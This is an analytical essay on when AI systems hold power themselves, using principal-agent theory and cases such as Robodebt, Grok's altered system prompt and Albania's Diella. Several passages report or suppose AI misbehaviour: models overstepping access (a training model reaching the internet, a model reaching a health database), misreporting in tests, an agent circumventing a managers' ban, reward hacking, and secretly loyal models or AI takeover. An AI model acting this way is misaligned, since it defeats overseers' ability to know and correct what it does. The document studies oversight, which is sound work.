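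The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is good evidence that OpenAI could keep the model from the public, and so prevent it from having any power over them. It is weaker evidence about models already in use, because withdrawing one takes something away from customers, while holding back an unreleased model does not. If a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, it cannot recall the copies.

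It also matters whether developers can stop a system in time. Mint reports that on 20 September a different OpenAI model, which was in training and had no authorised internet access, found a way to reach a public chatbot. A monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. The company could have stopped the run at any time, but when the alarm was raised the model had already done what its developers had tried to prevent. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and, according to Bloomberg, resumed only after cutting off their internet access. That precaution reduces what the models can affect, even if their behaviour stays the same.

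Lazar does not separate these levels, and the result of his test depends on which one counts. If control over whether a system runs were enough, a prime minister who can dismiss any minister would hold all the ministers' power. If control over every act were necessary, the manager of a busy office would not control it. It makes more sense to ask whether anyone in charge could have noticed and prevented a particular effect in time. An employer who learns after a year that a clerk has been turning away qualified applicants can dismiss the clerk, but the clerk had power over those applicants all year because of what political scientists call agency slack.

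### A scoring rule, a chatbot and an agent

A fixed credit-scoring rule can affect people greatly, but it fails the rest of the test. The same application always gets the same score, and someone at the bank can change the formula or the cut-off. Lazar says that a system that simply applies pre-programmed rules might be only a tool, and that its subjects are really under the power of whoever put it in place. If the programmers have left and nobody at the bank is willing to change the code, the bank has lost some control, but the rule has not gained any power, because it still has no alternatives to choose between. At most, it has become part of a structure that constrains everyone.

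Lazar thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are "pretty clear cases" of systems that exercise power over their users. Chatbots meet the criteria of effects and alternatives fairly well. Hundreds of millions of people talk to them every week, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite evidence that these exchanges can shift political views. A chatbot can also summarise a dispute in many ways, and it adapts the summary to the question.

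The company's control over a chatbot makes it doubtful that the chatbot itself holds power. Nobody at the company reads an answer before the user does, but the company trains the model, writes its general instructions and can withdraw it. When a chatbot refuses a request under the company's terms of service, Lazar describes this as using the model to govern users. By his test, that power belongs to the company. He is also more cautious in his conclusion, where he writes of "a very real prospect" that AI systems themselves will exercise significant power.

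Users also have some control, since they can end a conversation or ask for the other side of an argument, but this does not protect them well against falsehoods. In the persuasion experiments, participants' suspicion that their partner was making things up had almost no relation to how much of what the partner said was inaccurate.

A chatbot could have power of its own only through effects that nobody at the company chose or could have caught, such as how much it stresses one consideration in a particular conversation. Each of these effects is probably too small to count as substantial if they vary from one conversation to the next. They may be substantial if they all push in the same direction, but then the developer can look for the pattern and has a chance to correct it. The exception would be a bias that was large, consistent and either hard to detect or hard to train away. Whether any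 current chatbot has such a bias is an empirical question, so "pretty clear" seems too strong.

A long-running agent comes closer to counting as a holder of power. Suppose a firm gives an agent a goal and lets it work for days with access to email, files and payments. Chai and Railton's example of a driverless taxi shows why people accept such arrangements. A passenger who had to specify every manoeuvre would gain little from the taxi, and the car cannot consult anyone before it swerves to avoid an accident. The firm's agent likewise decides how to pursue its goal and completes many actions before anyone checks them. Some of those actions may affect people who never agreed to deal with it.

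People who supervise such an agent depend heavily on its account of what it has done. If it leaves out an action, they cannot reverse that action and have no reason to change the agent's instructions or switch it off. Because inaccurate reports weaken all of these controls, the misreporting in the GPT-6.1 Astra tests matters more to the holder view than the unauthorised steps do.

An AI system can escape control without having power over anyone. It is hard to name anyone who was substantially affected by the agent that reached a public chatbot. Rai mentions a potentially stronger case, in which an experimental OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system's database. If that model could alter or disclose patients' records before anyone could stop it, it had power over those patients by Lazar's test while it had access, because the test does not require power to last.

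### AI as a societal actor

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) makes the much broader argument that some AI systems have become a fourth kind of societal actor, alongside people, the state and enterprises, and wield power in their own right.

On one view, an AI system functions as an actor when others must orient their behaviour around it and treat its outputs as decisions that require a response, and when they cannot easily bypass or override it. The system need not be conscious or have intentions. Examples include a bank that freezes an account because a fraud-detection system flagged it, and the millions of drivers who change their route to follow a navigation program. Proponents argue that courts and governments came to treat corporations as actors because everyone was already negotiating with them and regulating them, not because anyone thought a corporation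 had a soul.

These criteria show influence, which is less than power in Lazar's sense. The fixed scoring rule meets all of them. Borrowers arrange their finances to suit it, the bank's staff treat its output as a decision, and a rejected applicant cannot get around it. A lottery for school places would meet them too. Neither needs the ability to act otherwise to meet the criteria, and both may be under somebody's complete control.

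The criterion about overriding a system also fails to distinguish the people subject to it from the people in charge of it. The applicant cannot override the scoring rule, but the bank can, so the applicant's helplessness is evidence of the bank's power. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues exclude markets because a market has no clear boundaries and is only the sum of what many participants do. This keeps them from counting everything influential as an actor, but it does not exclude the scoring rule, which has clear boundaries and discrete outputs.

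Other parts of their account are more useful for showing that an AI system holds power. They say that AI actors are opaque even to their designers, who cannot fully interpret them, and that institutions build procedures around them until removing them becomes very disruptive. Opacity makes a system's general behaviour harder to correct, and the disruption makes it harder to switch off. If either problem went far enough, nobody would have effective control. But that would have to be shown for each system, and people's responses to its outputs are not enough to show it.

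Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could reply that their claim is a functional one, made to help with governance, and that regulators should not wait for proof of independence before they examine a system that affects millions of people. That is reasonable, because influence on that scale deserves scrutiny whoever is behind it. But a regulator who treated the bank's scoring rule as the actor might overlook the managers who could change it.

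## Finding the people who hold power through a deployed system

An AI system in everyday use usually depends on several organisations, so finding the people who hold power through it takes some work. One company owns the chips and the data centre, often renting them out as a cloud service. A developer trains the model. A deployer builds it into a product or uses it in an institution, operators run it daily, and users act on what it produces. Regulators, including courts and legislatures, set limits on all of them. Any of these parties may have power through the system, and so may someone with no official role in it.

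### Five questions to ask of each party

It helps to start with a particular effect on particular people, such as the suspension of a parent's housing benefit. "Who controls the system?" is too broad a question, because the party that decides whose payments stop may have no say over where the system stores their data. For each party, an investigator can then ask:

1. Can it set the goal, meaning the result that the system should produce?
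2. Can it change the instructions, including the model's training, its written directions and any cut-off that turns a score into a decision?
3. Can it stop the system, or reverse what the system has done?
4. Can it replace the system with another, or do the work without one?
5. Does it collect the gain, whether in money, votes or influence?

Contracts and laws show who has the right to do these things. Effective control also requires the ability to do them, so the investigator needs to know who has the passwords, who would notice a problem, and how long it took to stop the system the last time anybody did. A right to audit a model is of little use to an agency that employs nobody who could carry out the audit.

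Setting a system's goal or instructions matters more than being able to stop it, because a party that can only stop the system can prevent outcomes but not choose among them. For example, the local electricity company could shut down a benefits office, but it could not get a parent's payments restored.

Benefiting from a system is the weakest evidence of holding power through it. Dowding describes some groups as "systematically lucky" because they regularly get what they want without having to do anything, and he distinguishes this from power. Still, a party that gains a great deal and seems to control nothing deserves a second look, because it may not need to operate the system to hold power through it. Cyrus McCormick, for example, never had to touch the moulding machines that broke his workers' union.

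To sort the answers, the investigator can use Dahl's measure and ask whether each party could have changed this particular effect in time by acting differently.

### A benefits agency and its suppliers

Suppose a benefits agency buys a product that scores each claim from 0 to 100 for likelihood of overpayment. The vendor built the product on an AI laboratory's model, which runs in a cloud company's data centre. If a claim scores 80 or more, a caseworker receives a draft letter suspending the payments and decides whether to send it.

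| Party | Set the goal | Change the instructions | Stop the system | Replace it | Collect the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | No | No | Yes, but only as a whole | No | Rent |
| Laboratory | No | Partly, by retraining the model | Yes, by withdrawing the model | No | Usage fees |
| Vendor | Partly, by defining "overpayment" | Yes | Yes | Can swap the model | Licence fees |
| Agency managers | Yes | Only the cut-off | Yes | Yes, when the contract allows | Savings |
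| Caseworker | No | No | One claim at a time | No | Perhaps some time |
| Court | Can forbid it | Can order changes | Yes, if somebody sues | No | None |

No party passes every test. The managers come closest, but they depend on the vendor for everything except the cut-off. The caseworker uses the system and, on paper, can stop any claimant's suspension. But if she has to get through 80 files in an eight-hour day, she has six minutes for each, and her approval may be as much a formality as the loan officer's. The claimant is not in the table because she can only appeal.

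The answers can also change depending on which effect is being investigated. Suppose the laboratory updates its model, and the update raises the scores of people with irregular wages by five points. A parent's claim that scored 77 last month now scores 82, and she loses her payments. The laboratory caused the suspension, although nobody there knows that the agency exists. The managers could have prevented it by raising the cut-off to 85, but they did not know about the update. Only the vendor knew about both the update and the cut-off, so it was in the best position to prevent the harm.

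If power can have unintended effects, as Lukes holds, the laboratory had some power over this parent. It had no practical way to target her, whereas an agency manager could deliberately cut off people like her. But the laboratory has wider reach, since the same update may have shifted decisions at hundreds of other customers. An investigator who looked only at this agency would miss those effects.

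### Who decided on Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to reclaim money from people who had received welfare payments. Software took a person's income from annual tax records, spread it evenly across the year's fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported at the time. If the averaged figure was higher, the person had to prove they did not owe a debt, sometimes with payslips from years earlier.

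The law, however, tied payments to what people actually earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits would seem to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, including those when they earned nothing. The software would then show a debt the person did not owe.

A royal commission under the retired judge Catherine Holmes reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. Scott Morrison, then the minister for social services, took the proposal to the cabinet in 2015. It said that no new legislation was necessary and did not explain that the scheme relied on averaging. The commission concluded that Morrison had allowed the cabinet to be misled by never asking why the earlier warning had disappeared. He rejected that finding.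 The commission also concluded that the head of the department that ran the scheme had known the proposal was misleading and kept silent.

Ministers had therefore set the goal of saving money, officials had chosen the averaging rule, and either group could have stopped the averaging. The appeals tribunal had much less control. From 2017, some of its members ruled against debts based on averaging, but each ruling cancelled only one person's debt. The department did not appeal, and went on averaging. It stopped in November 2019, when it faced a test case in the Federal Court. A judge of that court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

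Robodebt ran on simple arithmetic, not a trained model, so it is an easy case for the instrument view. Even so, it was hard to trace who was behind it. The commission could compel ministers to testify and departments to hand over their emails, and it reported eight years after the scheme began. Most people who want to know who is behind a system don't have those powers.

### Grok's altered instructions

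With Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, the public had little more than the company's own statement. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up the false claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to people who had asked about something else. *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (404 Media, 2025) reports that one of them was a baseball podcast that had asked for a player's statistics.

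xAI said that at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's *system prompt*, the standing written instructions that a chatbot receives along with each user's question. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that the change had circumvented its review process. xAI reversed the change and promised to publish Grok's prompts, tighten its reviews and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. It did not say what had happened to the staff involved, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* points out.

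If this account is true, someone at xAI was able to change Grok's instructions without having the right to. For several hours that person influenced what a large audience read, and users could not see or remove the instruction. xAI could still stop or correct Grok, but did so only after the replies had gone out.

Outsiders cannot check xAI's claim that the prompt change was "unauthorized". The company had a reason to make that claim, because an approved instruction would have been far more embarrassing. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports that xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February. Even if the explanation was true both times, xAI had less control over its chatbot than its organisation chart suggests, because it could not stop its own staff from rewriting the chatbot's instructions.

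When a user asked Grok why it kept returning to the subject, it answered that its creators at xAI had instructed it to, according to SpaceDaily. Chatbots often describe their own workings inaccurately, so this answer would be poor evidence by itself, but it fits xAI's statement that the prompt contained such an instruction. However, a model normally cannot tell whether the person who put an instruction in its prompt had permission, so Grok's answer cannot settle the most important question, which is whether the instruction was authorized.

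People who write prompts do not fully control the results either. xAI removed a directive from the prompt after another scandal in July 2025, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler". Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. Whoever changed the prompt in May may not have wanted Grok to raise South Africa in an answer about baseball. That gap between instruction and behaviour limits the editor's power, but xAI could delete a few lines to take back any power Grok gained from it.

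### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system with an avatar in traditional dress, as the world's first virtual minister and promised that public tenders would become "100% incorruptible". Diella had started that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal.

DW reports that the presidential decree approving the cabinet made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister" and did not list Diella among the ministers. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed the system and oversees it. According to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026), Diella relies on technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

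There is little sign that Diella has decided anything. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) describes it as still technically a chatbot and quotes an IT expert who knows of no public evidence that it has become an autonomous decision-maker. *Albania Makes History with AI Cabinet Member* (McCarthy Tétrault, 2025) describes plans for Diella to take part in four stages of public procurement, with a human expert reviewing each recommendation. ABC Color reported that this role was still in development a year after the appointment. Rama has said that the government is not delegating final decisions to Diella, according to Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*.

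Rama sets the goal, AKSHI controls the instructions, and either could presumably switch Diella off. The suppliers could perhaps do so too by withdrawing their technology, but that would not let them choose who wins a tender. So far the gain has gone to Rama's government, mostly as publicity, including an award at a summit in Dubai. Anila Bisha, the actor whose face and voice Diella uses, has the best claim to be under somebody's power because of it. She has sued the government, saying that she agreed only to a chatbot for e-Albania and that strangers now call her "Minister Diella". The government says her lawsuit has no basis.

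If Diella ever ranks bids, AKSHI will matter much more. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that by August 2026 they had charged its director and deputy director, though nobody had yet been indicted, and that Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. The allegations are unproven, but they show why using a machine with no relatives or friends to favour would not be enough to make procurement honest. A corrupt official who could change its instructions would no longer need to bribe the people who used to compare the bids. The opposition politician Jorida Tabaku similarly warns that AI could become a black box that centralises power.

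Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the decrees that mention Diella. The court rejected the request in October 2026 and published its reasons in November. According to ATV, the court found that it lacked jurisdiction and did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions.

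The court's reasoning is close to a legal statement of the instrument view. According to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën", Kushtetuesja* (2026), the court described Diella as a platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently, and held that using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. Responsibility stays with the body or official that holds that power by law. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the court wants officials to be able to suspend such a system if somebody may have manipulated its data.

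This settles who has the right to decide on a tender in Albania, as a court could have done for loans at the loan officer's bank. But it can't determine what officials will do when they receive a ranking and have neither the time nor the expertise to question it.

### Systems with a hidden loyalty

In all these cases, the investigator can at least assume that the system's real goal is written down somewhere, in a prompt, a contract or a cabinet paper. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how that assumption could fail. An AI system could have a *secret loyalty*, appearing to serve the institution that uses it while advancing the interests of one person or a small group. The paper compares such a system to a human spy.

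An open loyalty is easier to trace. If a head of state demanded that military robots obey him above everyone else, other people could see the demand and resist it, and a legislature that objected would know what to forbid. Davidson and colleagues still fear open loyalty, because rulers have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, and obedient machines would remove that check.

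A secret loyalty would more likely come from inside the company that builds the models. In one scenario, AI systems have taken over most of the work of developing new AI, and the chief executive who controls them tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Each generation then helps build the next, until a government or an army buys the descendants. No employee has to join the plot, and few people remain in a position to notice it.

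The buyers would test the models first, but Davidson and colleagues give two reasons why testing might fail. The auditors might have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or they might not get enough access to the model's internal workings and training data. A secretly loyal system would be more sophisticated than a *backdoor*, a planted reaction to a few rare inputs, because it would pursue its master's interests flexibly in situations nobody had planned for.

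Davidson and colleagues do not claim that such systems exist. In April 2025, they wrote that trained deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that it would be very difficult to insert a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing. Researchers had built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them, but only as demonstrations. The scenario depends on AI far more capable than what existed then, and on institutions that hand important work to it. Davidson and colleagues also expect detection methods to improve.

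Grok's behaviour in May 2025 was easy to detect, unlike a well-made secret loyalty. Users noticed the political message within hours because it appeared in answers to questions about baseball. A model with a better-hidden loyalty would have answered those questions normally and tried to influence users only when it mattered, such as in the week before an election.

For the five questions, this means that a deployer may have the right and the technical means to stop a system but never learn of a reason to do so. Some of the precautions Davidson and colleagues propose are ways of getting honest answers. Auditors would examine the training data and code as well as the model's behaviour, and security measures would have to hold even against the company's own senior executives. Governments would buy military AI from several suppliers, so that one developer's hidden loyalty could not end up in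 every system.

The instrument view can accommodate this scenario because a person holds the power, but he could lose it to the AI. A model built to hide its aims looks much like one that developed hidden aims by accident, and Davidson and colleagues accept that a coup might succeed for a while until the AI systems behind it seized power for themselves. A commenter discussing *AI-enabled coups* on the online forum LessWrong goes further and thinks that anyone attempting such a coup would make an AI takeover much easier, since he would have to trust the AI and could hardly use other people to control it. The chief executive would need to ask the five questions about himself, and he might not get reliable answers either.

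### The problem of many hands

Sometimes an investigator finds nobody with enough control, even when there is no plot. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the *problem of many hands* in a 1980 article about public officials. He argued that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of "many hands" to computing in 1996, in "Accountability in a Computerized Society". One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s. The software contained errors, the manufacturer had removed hardware safety locks that earlier models had, and the operators had grown used to cryptic error messages. Many people contributed, but they did not have equal control. The manufacturer could have prevented the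 overdoses by keeping the locks. When an organisation says that many people share responsibility for a harm, it may not have looked for the party that could have prevented it alone.

In other cases no such party exists. In the benefits agency example, a claim would score 70 if everything worked well. The laboratory's update adds five points, the vendor's handling of irregular wages adds five, and an error in another department's records adds five more. The claim scores 85, above the cut-off of 80, and the payments stop. This time a ministry sets the cut-off and reviews it once a year, the caseworker sees only the final score, and a court would take months to rule.

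If just one of the three contributors (the laboratory, the vendor or the other department) had done better, the score would have been 80 and the suspension would still have gone ahead. So on Dahl's measure, none of them alone has power over the result. Any two of them together could have lowered the score to 75 and prevented the suspension. The three therefore have power jointly, though they may never have spoken to each other.

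The system does not hold power just because no person does. Nobody on a jammed motorway can clear the jam, but the jam has no power over the drivers, at least if only agents can have power. The scoring product, like the bank's fixed scoring rule, has no alternatives to choose between, so it gains no power when people lack control over it.

Lack of human control is also hard to establish, because an investigator has to show that the parties could not have prevented the effect even by cooperating. In this example, two phone calls might have been enough. Suppose, however, that the agency replaced the scoring product with an AI agent and told it to reduce overpayments. When the managers forbade it to suspend payments to parents with irregular wages, it began asking those parents for documents they could not obtain, and their payments lapsed. If nobody could have discovered this in time, there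 would be a real case that the agent held power over the parents, because it found another way to stop their payments after the managers forbade the first.

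## How delegated discretion can turn into power

The managers in that example gave the agent a task, and it ended up determining which parents got paid, a power they never decided to give it. Economists and political scientists have long studied how this happens among people, and they call it the *principal-agent problem*. A principal hands a task to someone who knows more about it or has more time for it, but whose aims differ somewhat from hers. Economists call that person the agent, but "delegate" is clearer here because "AI agent" already means something else.

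A delegate needs some discretion to be useful. *Agency slack* is the delegate's room to depart from the principal's wishes without being corrected. It exists partly because instructions have gaps, and partly because noticing and undoing what the delegate has done takes time and money.

### Why instructions have gaps

In theory, a principal could avoid the problem with a *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that specifies what the delegate will receive for every action in every possible circumstance. Real contracts are far less complete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of an order for 100 pounds of peas, to arrive next Tuesday, for $200. This seemingly complete contract doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

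People leave such gaps because they fail to think of a circumstance or decide that writing it down is not worth the trouble. They also leave out things that matter to both sides but that no court could verify. Sometimes they leave gaps on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate once they know more or to let a judge fill in the rest.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that most of the same reasons apply to *reward functions*, the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour during training. Designers overlook circumstances and save effort, and nobody knows how to turn some goals into a score. OpenAI trained a system on a boat-racing video game and rewarded it with points. The system scored highly by circling a group of targets without ever finishing the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard such errors as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

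Another of their examples shows why gaps often do little harm among people. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room. Later, a vase stands in its path, and the robot knocks it over because nothing in its reward concerns vases. A person paid by the box will walk around the vase even if her contract doesn't mention vases, because law and custom fill the gap. She knows she might have to pay for the vase, lose the job or get a bad name, and she would probably feel guilty.

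Today's language models have learned a lot about what people normally expect, and a robot running on one would probably go around the vase too. This knowledge makes the gaps smaller than they were in 2018, but it helps less when expectations conflict. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes contain equipment for trauma patients and the vase is sacred to them. If the principal isn't there to decide what to do, the delegate will decide.

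Writing more detailed instructions can make matters worse. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strongly rewarding what is easy to measure draws effort away from what is hard to measure, which is a reason to pay teachers a fixed salary rather than by their students' test scores. A benefits agency can easily count the money it saves by stopping overpayments, but it learns of a wrongly suspended claim only if the parent complains. If the agency rewards an AI system more strongly for savings, the system may wrongly suspend more claims.

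An AI system's goal can conflict with what people meant it to do, much as an employee's interests can conflict with an employer's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept that there seems to be a critical difference, since a human delegate has interests of his own while an AI system gets its goal from its designer. But the system follows the goal as the designer specified it, which may differ from what people meant. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call systems in this position *weakly strategic*. A *strongly strategic* system might also manipulate people or resist changes to its goal, a possibility they treated as speculative.

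### How far a delegate can go

A very simple model shows how much slack a delegate has. Let the principal want an outcome of 0 and the delegate an outcome of 10. Suppose that reversing a decision would cost the principal as much as a departure of 3. She will let anything up to 3 stand, because correcting it would cost her more than putting up with it. The delegate can therefore settle at 3 unopposed. If the cost of reversal rises to 12, she will put up with 10 as well, and the delegate gets everything it was after. In general, the outcome is

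*x* = min(*d*, *c*),

where *d* is the delegate's target and *c* is the cost of reversal. The principal's right to reverse the decision is the same throughout.

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a similar arrangement called *contingent delegation*. The delegate can start a project without approval, and the principal can stop it later. She loses something by stopping it, so she does so only when she would lose more by letting it continue. One of the paper's examples is a president. Others can use impeachment to take back the president's authority over certain decisions, but they rarely find it worth the trouble.

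The one-line model assumes that the principal sees every decision. Suppose she notices only one in four, and sets any departure greater than 3 that she notices back to 0. A delegate that always goes to 10 will then get 10 three times out of four and 0 otherwise, an average of 7.5, compared with the 3 it could get safely. The delegate does better by staying at 3 only if she notices more than seven decisions in ten, or if she can punish it as well as reverse what it did. If she notices one decision in four, the punishment would have to be a loss of more than 18 for the delegate, nearly twice the most it could gain.

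### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over what gets decided. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but limited control over it. The board may approve whatever the top executives want, and the executives often approve whatever their divisions propose.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal and a delegate face several possible projects that look alike until somebody investigates them. The principal learns what each project would bring with probability *E*, and the delegate does so with probability *e*. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the delegate recommends. If only the delegate is informed, she approves his proposal, because she might do worse by choosing blindly. The delegate therefore has real authority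 with probability

(1 − *E*)*e*.

Compare a manager who knows her field and has an average assistant with a manager who has little time and an excellent AI adviser.

| | *E* = 0.6, *e* = 0.5 | *E* = 0.1, *e* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| The principal's own choice prevails | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| The delegate's choice prevails | 0.20 | 0.855 |
| Neither is informed, and nothing happens | 0.20 | 0.045 |

The delegate's real authority has more than quadrupled, from 0.20 to 0.855, while formal authority has not changed. The second manager can still reject every proposal, and her job would have the same description in her organisation's rules as the first manager's.

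She may be better off for it. Let *B* be what the principal gains from her favourite project, and let α be the fraction of *B* that she can expect from the delegate's favourite. Leaving out the cost of investigating, her expected gain is

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

This comes to (0.6 + 0.2α)*B* for the first manager and (0.1 + 0.855α)*B* for the second. The second manager does better if α is above about 0.76. At α = 0.5, the second manager gets 0.53*B* and the first gets 0.70*B*. So giving up real authority can be sensible for a manager whose delegate mostly shares her aims. But she might misjudge α, and a manager who no longer investigates anything has few chances to discover the mistake.

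Her willingness to approve proposals blindly also depends on the assumption that the delegate's project will never leave her worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note that if one of the projects could hurt her, she can refuse to approve anything until the delegate rules that project out. This works if the evidence is *hard*, meaning that she can easily check it. An AI system's mathematical proof may be hard evidence if another program can verify it, but its summary of 400 pages of case files is not, because she would have to read the files to check it properly.

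In the model, overload and urgency both reduce *E*, and both are very common where people supervise AI. Overload reduces it because a superior with more subordinates learns less about what each is doing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic, which develops Claude, as Claude produced more code. Urgency reduces *E* because the principal loses more by waiting when a product will soon be obsolete, so she investigates briefly or not at all.

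In Aghion and Tirole's model, a firm always does best to keep its managers somewhat overstretched, because subordinates work harder on their ideas when their boss is too busy to overrule them. Overstretching supervisors makes much less sense with AI, since a system's effort on a task doesn't obviously depend on how likely someone is to reject the result. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think it might for a strongly strategic system, whose behaviour could depend on what it expects people to know. With other systems, a supervisor's ignorance does harm without producing the extra effort it produces in people.

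### What a low rate of overruling means

How often people overrule an AI system seems a natural measure of its real authority. Aghion and Tirole suggest the same measure for human subordinates, but they warn that it must be corrected for self-censorship, because a subordinate who knows that his favourite project will fail does not propose it.

The correction matters a great deal in the one-line model, where the principal overrules nothing whether reversal costs 3 or 12. The delegate stops at 3 in the first case but gets everything in the second. A reviewer who accepts 99 recommendations in 100 may have an excellent adviser or no time to read, or the adviser may have learned what she will let through. An agency could separate these possibilities better by slipping in some recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch.

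Anthropic has published figures on the oversight of its AI agents. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time. An online monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. Of the more than a billion decisions Anthropic analysed that month, the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in total. A separate system examines the agents' activity afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further review, and about 50 of the most serious reach a person.

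These figures show how little of the agents' activity people examine through this channel, since even among flagged transcripts only one in 2,000 reaches them. Staff also see some of the agents' work in other ways, such as when they review code. The figures don't measure how often people disagree with the agents, because an automated block involves no reviewer and an escalated case may turn out to be harmless.

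Anthropic could reply that it reserves human attention for the cases that deserve it. Aghion and Tirole would consider this policy reasonable, since they distinguish a superior who lets minor matters go to intervene in important ones from one who approves everything because she knows nothing. But the first kind of superior usually has some idea of which matters are important. At Anthropic, automated systems make most of that selection, so the policy is only as good as their choice of 50 cases.

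### The research that Claude "leads"

Along with those figures, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development (R&D) its models perform. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI to rate tasks from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, with no human involvement. At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises.

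Raj reports that, by this measure, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent. It did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured.

The index is a prototype. Anthropic built it from internal records, including Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate work AI produced carries risk. Anthropic was also rating its own product when investors had reasons to care about the result. The rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is large enough that something probably changed, but a different method could easily have given different percentages.

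When Claude leads a task in this sense, it carries the task out, but a person still requests it and can reject the result. So even if the 26 per cent were perfectly accurate, it would not mean that Claude holds a quarter of the power over Anthropic's research. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the index suggests that *e* has risen quickly, but Claude's real authority also depends on *E*, the chance that the supervisor knows enough to choose differently, which the index doesn't measure. The 26 per cent would count an experiment that Claude leads in the same way whether the researcher checks every step, and so may have as much control as before, or reads only the conclusion and has much less.

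### Reports, audits, dismissal and rivals

People have centuries of practice at controlling officials. They require reports, send auditors, dismiss officials who misbehave, and make officials compete with or check one another. Each method works differently on AI, and some work better.

Reports are the easiest way to raise *E*, but the delegate writes them. Aghion and Tirole show that a human subordinate gains by helping his superior learn more only if her favourite project would bring him more than a fraction *e* of what he would get from his own, where *e* is the probability that he is informed. The better a delegate understands the work, therefore, the harder it is to rely on his reports. A subordinate who is informed half the time will share what he knows if the fraction is above one half, but one who is informed 95 per cent of the time will do so only if it is above 0.95, because he gives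 up more real authority by informing her.

This result is about delegates who pursue their own aims, but many AI systems that report inaccurately may simply have learned to report badly. In either case, instead of relying on reports, supervisors can record everything an AI agent does on their computers, which they cannot do with officials. These records do not depend on the agent's honesty, but they are far too long for people to read, so Anthropic needs automated systems to choose which ones its staff should see.

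Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest watching when a system asks for help. Human intervention interferes more with a badly aligned system's goal than with a well-aligned one's, so willingness to ask might be a sign of good alignment. But they recognize that if overseers simply counted requests, a system could exploit this by asking about harmless matters and going ahead alone on the rest.

Audits of AI can be far more thorough than audits of people. An auditor can give a copy of a benefits system the same claim a thousand times and change only the claimant's pattern of wages, which no ministry could do with a clerk. But a capable system might behave differently when something in the claim suggests a test, and the auditor may have no way to tell.

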